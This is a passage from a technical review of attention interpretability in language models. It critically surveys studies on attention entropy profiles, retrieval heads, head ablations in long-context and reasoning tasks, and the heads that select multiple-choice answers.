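| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy, third input | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy, average | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Weight on the answer, third input | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight on the answer, average | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Neither the average entropy curve nor the average curve for weight on the answer matches any of the five inputs. The average entropy falls smoothly, as it would if the model narrowed its attention a little at every layer. The average weight on the answer stays low and flat across several layers, as it would if each of them put some attention on the answer.

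Attention does peak at different layers for different real inputs. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning*, tested a model that answers questions about images. They used 500 images, each with two questions about different objects. On average, attention separated the object asked about from the other one most clearly in the middle layers. But the layer with the strongest attention to the right object varied a lot between questions.

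Their paired questions are also a good control. In one example, the model attended to much the same parts of the picture for both questions in an early layer, but in a middle layer it attended to a boat for one question and to grass for the other. Sinks and any general preference for certain positions should be roughly the same for both questions, so a difference between the two maps has to come from the question. The same design would work for long documents if one kept the documents fixed, asked two questions whose answers are in different documents, and compared the maps head by head.

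Averaging over the tokens of the model's answer has a similar effect. Say the answer is 40 tokens long, and a head needs a certain passage only while the model writes two of them. If it gives the passage 0.80 of its attention at those two tokens and 0.02 at the other 38, the average is

(2 × 0.80 + 38 × 0.02) / 40 ≈ 0.06

In longer reasoning, different steps may also need different passages. Attention could then be narrow at each step but look spread out when averaged over the whole answer.

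The cache tests offer some indirect evidence that this matters. H2O ranks tokens by attention added up over the whole text so far, whereas SnapKV-D uses only the attention from the latest 128 tokens. On the reasoning models, Liu and colleagues found that SnapKV-D was routinely better, by as much as 72% to 37% in the table above. This would be expected if the tokens a model needs now differ from those it has attended to most overall. But the two methods also differ in how often they discard tokens, which may explain some of the gap.

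### Entropy profiles from three models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured attention entropy at every layer of several small models, using Wikipedia text. The table's last column converts the entropy H to e^H, the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the attention equally.

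| Model | Shape of the profile | Entropy at selected layers | Equivalent number of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B (24 layers) | Steady fall | 3.91 at layer 1, 0.79 at layer 23 | 50, 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | W | 0.91 at layer 3, 2.25 at layer 8, 1.02 at layer 14 | 2.5, 9.5, 2.8 |
| GPT-2 small (12 layers) | Rises and falls repeatedly | 2.32 at layer 12 | 10 |

Only OPT looks like a funnel. In the Llama model, which is from the same family as the one in Cai and colleagues' main example, attention is most concentrated in the early layers and spreads out again in the middle ones. A plot of every sixth layer could easily miss this shape. Even in OPT, the fall doesn't show that attention narrows to anything useful, because these figures include attention to sinks.

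*Sparse Growing Transformer* describes its three-phase entropy profile as universal across the open models it covers, but the differences among these three models count against that claim. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measure entropy. *Sparse Growing Transformer* uses only the last token of each prompt and corrects for length, while Dangal and Shakya average over many positions.

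Dangal and Shakya also measured how attention falls with distance. They picked random positions in 512-token texts and averaged the weight on the token d places back, over all heads and layers. The average weight was lower at 95 tokens than at 5 tokens by 81% in OPT, 87% in Llama 3.2 1B and 91% in GPT-2.

The pattern broke at a distance of exactly 100 tokens, where the average weight was 3.7 times its value at 5 tokens in the Llama model and 2.6 times in OPT. Because of how they sampled positions, the token 100 places back was sometimes the first token of the text, which is an attention sink, so they excluded that distance from the analysis. The jump was easy to spot because it was so large and isolated, but a sink that slightly affected every distance would have been much harder to notice.

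### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya then intervened on the attention itself. They had proposed that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks pass context from one to the next along a text. If so, and if average attention measures how strongly a model uses these tokens, giving them more attention should help the model retain earlier context.

They added a constant δ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

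weight on token j ∝ exp(scoreⱼ + δ) if j is a function word, exp(scoreⱼ) otherwise

Setting δ to 2, the largest value used, multiplies a function word's attention weight relative to any other token's by e², about 7.4. The measured effect was far smaller because the weights must sum to 1. At a distance of 5 tokens, average attention to function words rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B (24%).

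The extra attention brought no consistent benefit. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. On Dangal and Shakya's measure of degradation, OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but lost up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points.

Function words did seem to matter in other tests. Replacing prepositions in OPT hurt its predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries also did less damage than inserting random content words, but this comparison is less fair because the random words went in at random places. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information stored in their vectors, and that average attention describes how a model processes text but doesn't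 control it.

The experiment has several limits. All the models are small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters. The intervention results for the two Llama models come from only two random seeds each. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention had shifted only at a distance of 5 tokens, but the main null results are at 40 to 90 tokens. They point out that a sink could have absorbed the extra attention at those distances.

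The intervention also pushed every head in every layer towards the same tokens, including heads that might have been suppressing something or doing an unrelated job. A few heads could well depend on attention to function words, but the harm to other heads could have cancelled the benefit of strengthening those. So I read the result as evidence against using the average to steer the model, and as much weaker evidence about individual heads.

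Dangal and Shakya's last experiment is less convincing. They gave the models four facts about invented names and checked whether the right name outranked the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. But attention falls less steeply in OPT, so a simple prediction would also have favoured OPT. A better argument for their view is that both models improved from about 36% at 10 tokens as the distance grew and average attention shrank. This argument is uncertain too, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

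They also warn that cache methods which rank tokens by attention may throw away important ones. The reasoning tests give mixed evidence on this. SnapKV-D, H2O and PyramidKV all rank tokens by attention, but the first two did best on the reasoning models and PyramidKV nearly failed. The success of the first two doesn't really conflict with Dangal and Shakya's results, because the cache methods use each head's attention on the text at hand, while Dangal and Shakya tested an average over everything.

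### What averages are good for

Averages work much better for explaining other averages. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the attention each head gives from one vocabulary item to another, such as from "was" to "October", over a large body of text. They call the resulting table a mean field.

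They used it to predict how the average vector for each word changes from layer to layer. If Pₛₜ is the average attention from word s to word t, cₜ the average vector for t, and v the function that turns a vector into what the head copies, the head's predicted contribution to s is

ẑₛ = Σₜ Pₛₜ v(cₜ)

They added up these contributions, applied the layer's MLP, and used the result as the input to the next layer. The calculation uses the model's real vectors only at the start. The table shows how well the predicted directions matched the real average vectors of the 1,000 most common tokens, where 1 is a perfect match.

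| Attention used for the prediction | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for each head and layer | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| How often words appear near each other, ignoring the model's attention | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Same average for every attending word | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Average over all layers | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The first method scored 0.82 on Qwen3-14B. It did less well on two Llama models, mainly because applying the MLP to an average vector is a poor approximation in those models. In the two models in the table, the prediction got worse when Adler and colleagues averaged over layers or over the attending words, so even a description of average behaviour needs some of the detail that a typical depth profile leaves out.

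They also tested when averages can replace attention while the model processes real text. They took training checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and replaced every head's output with a prediction from the averages. They did this for the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65% of the text. The prediction depends on which words are present but not on their order.

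For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement barely changed the loss, even though the loss had already fallen a long way. From about step 128 the replacement began to raise the loss. The increase grew sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models, and kept growing until the end of training. Average attention therefore describes a barely trained model fairly well, but a trained model depends on departures from that average.

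Adler and colleagues use those departures as a measurement. For a head whose actual output is z and whose predicted output is ẑ, the deviation is

D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

A head's deviation is zero when its output points in the predicted direction. A head can deviate because it attends to unusual tokens, or because the tokens it attends to contain information specific to this text. An attention map would not show the second cause.

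When they ranked the heads of GPT-2 by deviation on ordinary text, heads that earlier work had linked to learning from the prompt ranked near the top. Some heads that track position did too, so a high deviation isn't enough to tell what a head does. They then gave a model examples of a task, took the deviations of the highest-ranked heads, and added them to its processing of a new prompt. The model then performed the task about as well as when they chose the heads by the usual, slower method of intervening on them to measure their effects.

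## Long documents and written reasoning: the few heads that find the needed passage

Averaging attention over a layer can hide the few heads that retrieve a passage, so several groups have scored heads individually and then switched off those with the highest scores. The results are some of the best evidence that attention to a particular passage matters for the answer, although the groups disagree about which heads retrieve the passage.

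### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. A common needle is that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for heads that copy. Each time the model writes a token from the needle, they check where a head attends most. If that position is the same token in the needle, the head counts as having copied it. Then

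retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. A head with an average above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

The score depends only on which position gets the most weight. A head that gives the right token 0.45 of its attention and the first token 0.55 scores 0, while a head that gives the right token 0.05 scores 1 if every other position gets less. The score can therefore miss heads that split their attention between the right token and a sink.

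In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. In Llama 2 7B, 5% of the 1,024 heads is about 50. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) reports a higher proportion of retrieval heads in models with fewer, wider heads.

The strongest retrieval heads are mostly in the middle of the network, but they are spread over many layers. The heads that Wu and colleagues label are in layers 6 to 19 of a long-context Llama 2 7B and layers 11 to 23 of Yi 6B, both of which have 32 layers. Retrieval is therefore not confined to a single layer, and a depth profile would show a broad hump at most.

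### Switching the heads off

In the published version, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that masking the top 20 retrieval heads in the long-context Llama model lowered its needle score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 after masking 20 random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, all three models they tested scored below 50. When the strongest heads were masked, a model might mention the needle's sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, and when more were masked, it made up an answer.

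They also tested Mistral 7B on questions about recent news articles, on GSM8K (school maths) and on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). For the last two, the model wrote out its reasoning first.

| Task | No heads masked | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
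| GSM8K (accuracy) | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |

The news result is easy to interpret because masking random heads made almost no difference. The reasoning results are harder to interpret because masking 100 random heads more than halved the GSM8K score, so some of the damage from masking retrieval heads probably comes from masking heads in general. Wu and colleagues add that masking hardly affects answers given without reasoning. On GSM8K, though, the model got only 2% to 3% right without reasoning, so its score could hardly fall. MMLU is better evidence for their claim, since accuracy without reasoning stayed between 54% and 57% in every condition.

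Wu and colleagues say only that their control heads were random, so many of them may have come from layers that matter less. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing control heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. The damage was specific to masking the retrieval heads. On inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, masking heads identified on 8,000-token inputs cut accuracy to 9.1% for finding text and to zero for finding images.

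### Choosing heads by attention from the question

A head might attend to the right passage without copying any of it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each head by the total attention from the question to the needed passages, averaged over the question's tokens. The question comes after the documents, so this attention can be measured before the model writes anything. The method therefore requires someone to label the needed passages, but it doesn't require an answer. They used 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval dataset to choose the heads.

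In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by copying. Masking the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the copying heads did much less damage, even though the copying heads had been chosen using that test. In Qwen2.5 7B, the new set was clearly more important when 16 heads were masked, but the gap narrowed at 32.

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to retrieve passages, ranking them by the attention they received. The table shows the percentage of needed passages that this ranking recovered on LongMemEval.

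| Heads used for the ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 best by copying | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 best by attention from the question | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The second and fourth rows directly measure how much information averaging over all heads loses. The average still carries a good deal of information about which passage is relevant, but 16 well-chosen heads carry more.

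*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) argues that this kind of score is only correlational, because a head may attend to the right region without contributing to the answer. Its alternative method replaces the evidence with text from another document and measures how much each head's attention to that region changes. This rules out heads that attend there whatever the text contains. But the method still measures only attention, so it doesn't establish that the answer depends on the head.

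### Choosing heads by what they write

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied questions whose answers require understanding the needle rather than copying the words that match the question. In their illustration, the right answer is a person called Yuki, and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One gives it an attention weight of 0.30 but does not raise the logit of "Yuki", while the other gives it only 0.08 but raises that logit by 1.3.

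They score heads by this second quantity. For position j, with value vector vⱼ and attention weight aⱼ, the contribution to the answer's logit is

φⱼ = aⱼ (u · W_O vⱼ)

where u is the direction in the residual stream that raises that logit. Unlike the value-weighted contributions used for BERT, this shows whether what the head writes helps the answer. The head's score is its total contribution from the needle minus its average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text.

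The table shows how ablating the top 50 heads by each score affected Qwen3 8B. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L after ablation |
| --- | --- |
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Copying, on the same type of question | 0.337 |
| Copying, on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer | 0.000 |

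Ablating random heads left the score at 0.358 or higher. But the last method's advantage over plain attention varied across the six models. The two methods were about equal on two models, and on Gemma 3 27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention did far more damage, leaving the score at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the last method.

Gema and colleagues ablated the heads by replacing each head's query with its average query. This leaves the OV circuit intact, but where the head attends no longer depends on the question. The collapse is therefore especially relevant to attention maps, because it is good evidence that the model depends on these heads attending selectively.

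Ablating heads that contribute strongly to the answer from text outside the needle did about as little damage as ablating random heads. This suggests that the lower score in the main ablation was not just the result of removing heads that raise the right answer's logit. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic also survived the main ablation, so it had not broken the model in general.

The ranking of individual heads is much less certain. On Qwen3 8B, only two of the top ten heads were also in the top ten by activation patching, so Gema and colleagues treat the heads as important as a group. Most of the high-scoring heads in the Qwen3 models are in late layers, whereas the copying score also selects heads in early and middle layers.

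*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) makes a similar comparison in models that read images. It ranks heads once by how well they point to the right image and once by how much recoverable information they write about it. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads appear in both rankings. The study concludes that the heads that both point and write do the retrieving.

### Necessary, sufficient, and different for each token

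All these ablations test whether heads are necessary. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) also tests whether they are sufficient. It takes a head's output from a prompt with a question about one record and patches it into a prompt with the same context but a different question. The head counts as sufficient if the patch makes that record more probable, which is a weak standard because the answer need not change.

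A fixed list of heads may also be too simple. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test separately to each generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 heads did so at some point. Masking the heads active at each step hurt performance more than masking the same number, on average, of heads from the fixed list. When they masked 20 of the active heads, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though other heads from the fixed list took over some of the copying.

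The active heads change from token to token, but they seem to come mostly from a pool of about 100. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that even a long fixed list misses most of the active heads. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, and found only 0.12 when the fixed list was the top 100 heads. But with 13 active heads, the similarity would be only 13/100 = 0.13 even if all of them were on the list, so 0.12 means that about 12 of the 13 were. With a list of 20, the reported 0.35 corresponds to eight or nine of the 13.

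The masking comparison also favours the active heads by design. Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find the heads attending to the token the model was about to copy, then removed exactly those heads, whereas a fixed list is chosen without that information.

### Questions whose relevant passage changes with depth

The needle test has one relevant passage, but a question such as "What was the population of Chicago when the Great Fire happened?" may need two, because the model has to find the date of the fire before it can look for the right population figure. In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) examined how attention moves between such passages in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. They used MuSiQue, a dataset that breaks each question into sub-questions and labels the paragraph that answers each one.

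At every layer, they averaged the attention from the question to the document over all heads. They scored each paragraph by the highest average weight from any question token to any of its tokens. They then recorded how highly each layer ranked the paragraph for each sub-question.

Earlier layers favoured the paragraph for the first sub-question, which does not depend on the others, while later layers favoured the paragraphs for sub-questions that depend on others. Most of the layers that ranked paragraphs well were in the second half of the network. Fu and colleagues interpret the shift as the model building up context, so that it can look for the second fact once it has the first.

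This movement differs from the narrowing in the table study. In a plot of attention to only the paragraph with the final answer, the early attention to the first paragraph would look like a failure to find the target. Adding up the attention to all the needed paragraphs could also hide the movement, because the total could stay flat while attention moved from one to another.

The order fits what Biran and colleagues found for recalled facts, where the intermediate person became readable in earlier layers than the final answer. But Fu and colleagues' study is observational and doesn't test whether the later step depends on the earlier one. A simpler explanation is that early layers might match words and later layers meaning, without any step using the result of another. The paragraph for the first sub-question would then stand out earlier because it probably shares more words with the question,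 which has to name its starting point. Fu and colleagues also describe the shift from smoothed curves of average ranks, which may hide large differences between questions.

A knockout experiment could distinguish between these explanations by blocking attention to the first paragraph in the early layers and measuring whether attention to the second paragraph falls in the later ones. If the model were only matching meanings, attention to the second paragraph should mostly remain.

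### Right passage, wrong answer

Language models often do worse on questions about the middle of a long text than about its beginning or end, a problem known as "lost in the middle". To check whether attention has the same problem, Fu and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.2 3B whose highest attention weight was on the needle, the passage needed to answer the question. In documents of about 100,000 tokens, the number did not drop when the needle was in the middle. They conclude that attention suffers less from this problem than the model's answers do.

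They did not score the model's answers in this test, so the test doesn't show that the same model attended to the needle and then answered wrongly. Zhang and colleagues give better evidence that this happens. They had models check claims about whole books, first ranking the chapters by attention and then rereading only the top three.

| Model | Needed chapters among the top three | Accuracy after rereading them |
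| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.5% | 76.7% |

The small model's heads found almost as many of the needed chapters, but the model answered correctly less than a third as often. Chapters average nearly 4,000 tokens, so it may have missed the important sentence in a chapter its heads had found. Most of the accuracy gap must still come from something other than choosing chapters. For Llama 3.1 8B, rereading only the selected passages improved results by more than 10% over reading the full text. Its heads had identified useful passages that the model did not use well the first time.

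A model can still answer wrongly when a head attends to the right place. The head's OV circuit may write nothing useful, as in the "Yuki" illustration. Another passage may push the model more strongly towards a different answer. The model may not rely on the heads that attend correctly, which counting heads would not show. The attention weight may also be small, because in a text of 100,000 tokens a head's highest weight can easily be only 0.01.

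Other wrong answers come from failing to find the passage. When the models invented an answer to a needle question, Wu and colleagues found that the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the input, the usual attention sink. The retrieval score could not have shown this, because an invented answer contains few tokens from the needle and so gets a low score wherever the heads attend. Attention weights therefore help distinguish the two kinds of failure. When a model answers wrongly, the search probably failed if its important heads attend to the sink, but the problem probably comes later if they attend to the right passage.

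### Heads that return to key sentences

A reasoning model writes out its work before answering, so the passages it needs may be its own earlier sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that repeatedly attend to particular sentences and compared these attention patterns with two causal measures. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 48 layers and 1,920 heads, which DeepSeek had trained to reason. Their main data are 20 solutions, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard maths problems, with an average of 144 sentences per solution.

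For each head, they averaged the attention that every sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. A head's kurtosis was fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads.

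These heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences with calculations. They were more common in late layers in the Qwen model, but not in a smaller reasoning model based on Llama. Bogdan and colleagues also compared each reasoning model with its base model. In Qwen, the sentences that attracted most attention received 1.8 times as much in the reasoning model as in the base model, but in Llama there was no difference.

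The first causal measure is resampling. Bogdan and colleagues cut a solution off just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence:

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The fourteenth sentence of its solution proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads to the correct answer. That sentence had the highest importance in the solution, although it contains no calculation.

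The other measure, attention suppression, blocks attention to one sentence in every layer and head and records how much the model's predictions change at each later sentence. In the same solution, it linked the first sentence expressing doubt about the answer of 20 to the later one pointing out that the model's two answers disagree.

### How well the measures agree

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
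| --- | --- |
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Receiver-head attention correlated positively with importance in resampling in 18 of the 20 solutions, but the correlation was weak. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 means they rank two random sentences in the same order only about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. For example, sentences that check earlier work attracted a lot of attention from receiver heads but had fairly low importance in resampling.

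Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the measures cover partly different things. Resampling includes effects that pass through the text written in between, while suppression is meant to measure direct effects. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't make receiver-head attention a reliable way to pick out the sentence that decided an answer. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can collect, since early sentences compete with fewer others for it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but they made only a minimal correction for it.

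They also ablated the receiver heads on 32 problems and, for comparison, control heads from the same layers. With no heads ablated, the model was right 64.1% of the time.

| Heads ablated | Receiver heads | Control heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 128 heads ablated, neither group differed significantly from the intact model. The difference at 512 heads is statistically significant, but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads, whereas ablating only 20 made a large difference on the needle test. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long solution gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads.

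*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a clearer result from a narrower test. It studies Qwen and Gemma models as they reason through lists of cities and flowers, and identifies the heads that look up the next item. Zeroing those heads on new inputs hurt the models' ability to produce that item more than zeroing the same number of other heads in the same layers did.

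## Multiple-choice questions: why a head attends to the correct option

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", an attention map may show the last token attending to option B in a late layer. That explains where the letter came from, but not why the head attended to B rather than another option. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues consider explaining why heads attend where they do the core remaining problem in the study of attention. Multiple choice is their main example because all the interesting logic is in how the head selects an option.

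Picking the letter is also a separate skill from knowing the answer. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where random guessing scores 25%. They scored each model by the letter it ranked highest, then by the option text it ranked highest.

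| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has learned some of the answers but can't convert them into letters. It also scored at chance when it only had to pick the option containing a given word fragment. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) likewise warn that a model may have learned the right answer and still have trouble selecting the matching letter.

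### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla 70B

Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. To find the components that act directly on the answer, Lieberum and colleagues measured how much the output of each head and MLP raised the logit of the correct letter relative to the average logit of the four letters. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

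They then ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on a second question that had a different answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question's answer.

Patching the components one at a time gave less clear results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, and almost all 45 had a negative effect when the right answer was B. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this but suspected self-repair, as in GPT-2 small's name circuit.

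They sorted the 32 heads roughly into four groups by their value-weighted attention from the last token.

| Group | Where the heads attend |
| --- | --- |
| Correct-letter heads | The letter of the right option |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally |
| Single-letter heads | Mostly one fixed letter, whatever the answer |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The correct-letter heads attend to the letter itself, which comes before the text of its option. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "B" cannot contain anything about the text that follows it. It could contain information about earlier options, and one head may use this, but in general that vector is not enough to identify the correct letter. The information about which letter to choose has to come mainly from the query at the last token.

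Using path patching, Lieberum and colleagues traced this information in the query to three earlier heads, in layers 19 to 26, which they call content gatherers. These heads attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text. The most influential one, in layer 24, has little direct effect on the output but strongly affects where the correct-letter heads attend. The correct-letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40. So the last token attends first to the text of the right option and then, many layers later, to its letter.

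This explains how the model finds the letter once it has found the right text, but how the content gatherers find that text is still an open question. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that these heads' queries contain a compressed version of the question, which matches the text that best answers it.

### How far a three-dimensional account held

Lieberum and colleagues next tried to work out what the correct-letter heads match on. They split each query and key into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average:

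q = q̄ + δq, k = k̄ + δk

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The first two terms are the same for every letter, so they cannot help the head choose between letters. Of the other two, only δq · δk depended on which answer was right. The query therefore changes with the answer to specify which letter to attend to, rather than staying fixed and matching any correct letter.

Three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variation in these deviations. When Lieberum and colleagues discarded the rest and patched in the resulting attention, it worked as well as attention computed from the full queries and keys. In the three-dimensional space, the keys of the four letters form a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer points towards the matching corner. Any four points fit in three dimensions, so the number three is not surprising. The more informative result is that the heads worked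 without the rest of their queries and keys.

The directions might encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the labels and the prompt's layout shouldn't matter.

| Change to the prompt | Result with three dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | About as good as before |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to half of the loss |
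| Numbers instead of letters | Uninformative, because Chinchilla itself did badly |

With new letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but less strongly. The heads therefore seem to use a general feature for an item's place in a list as well as something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a few lines of pseudocode for these heads, in which the query holds the number of the correct item. They warn that such names are only approximately correct and that they tested the heads only on multiple-choice questions.

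### Choosing the place before the label

Smaller open models also seem to handle an option's position and its label separately. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024, *Answer, Assemble, Ace*) took questions that a model answered correctly in two versions, with the right answer in a different position in each. They ran one version and replaced the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, with its value from the other version.

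In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 24 did not change the answer, but patching at layer 24 switched it to the other version's letter. A single head in that layer caused this switch. The logit lens showed the largest increases for the right letter only at layers 26 and 29. The model had therefore selected an option before the letter was easy to read from its vectors.

In the later layers, one to four heads out of 32 had a noticeable effect on the letters. The MLPs raised all the letters about equally, so the preference for one letter came from attention.

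When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not options in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same at layer 23 of 28. In another test on Olmo, the researchers kept the right option in the same position but patched between prompts with letters and prompts with numbers. Layer 29 was again the important layer. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 encodes the symbol found there.

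This would fit the partly general feature in Chinchilla. It also suggests that unusual labels cause trouble because the model has fewer layers left to finish the answer.

The ability to answer multiple-choice questions can appear suddenly in training. On questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", the base version of Olmo 7B went from near-chance to nearly 100% accuracy between training steps 80,000 and 100,000.

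### Gather and aggregate heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found an even more concentrated mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. They removed layers from the top of the model one at a time. Its scores on knowledge tasks fell steadily, but its MMLU score held up with only the first 18 of its 32 layers and collapsed when they removed one more. They then removed all but one head from each of the last two layers of the 18-layer model.

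| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in layer 16 and one in layer 17 | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only the one in layer 17 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only the one in layer 16 | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Without either head, the model guesses at random on MMLU but does as well as before on the knowledge tasks, which score the full text of each answer. In the layer-16 head, which Bick and colleagues call a gather head, the line break after each option attends to the tokens of that option, including its letter. In the layer-17 head, which they call an aggregate head, the last token then attends to these line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the correct option.

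They also tested the attention patterns by allowing gather heads to attend only within an option and aggregate heads only to the final token of each option. With these restrictions, the pruned models were as accurate on MMLU as the unmodified ones, so attention to other tokens is evidently unnecessary for this task.

Accuracy collapsed to chance partly because the pruning had already removed other heads that might have taken over. Bick and colleagues also tested the full model on looking up values in a list of 20 pairs, such as "scallops: 84". Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

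Because the heads also matter for this lookup task, Bick and colleagues consider "correct-letter head" too narrow a name and use the broader "aggregate head" for the same thing. This may be premature, because Chinchilla and Llama apparently get from the correct text to its letter in different ways. The correct-letter heads in Chinchilla attend to the letter before the option, while the aggregate head in Llama attends to the line break after it. Lieberum and colleagues considered whether the letter might first move to the option's text, as it does in Llama, but ruled this out for Chinchilla because its heads attend to the letters.

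### Breaking a score into pairs of features

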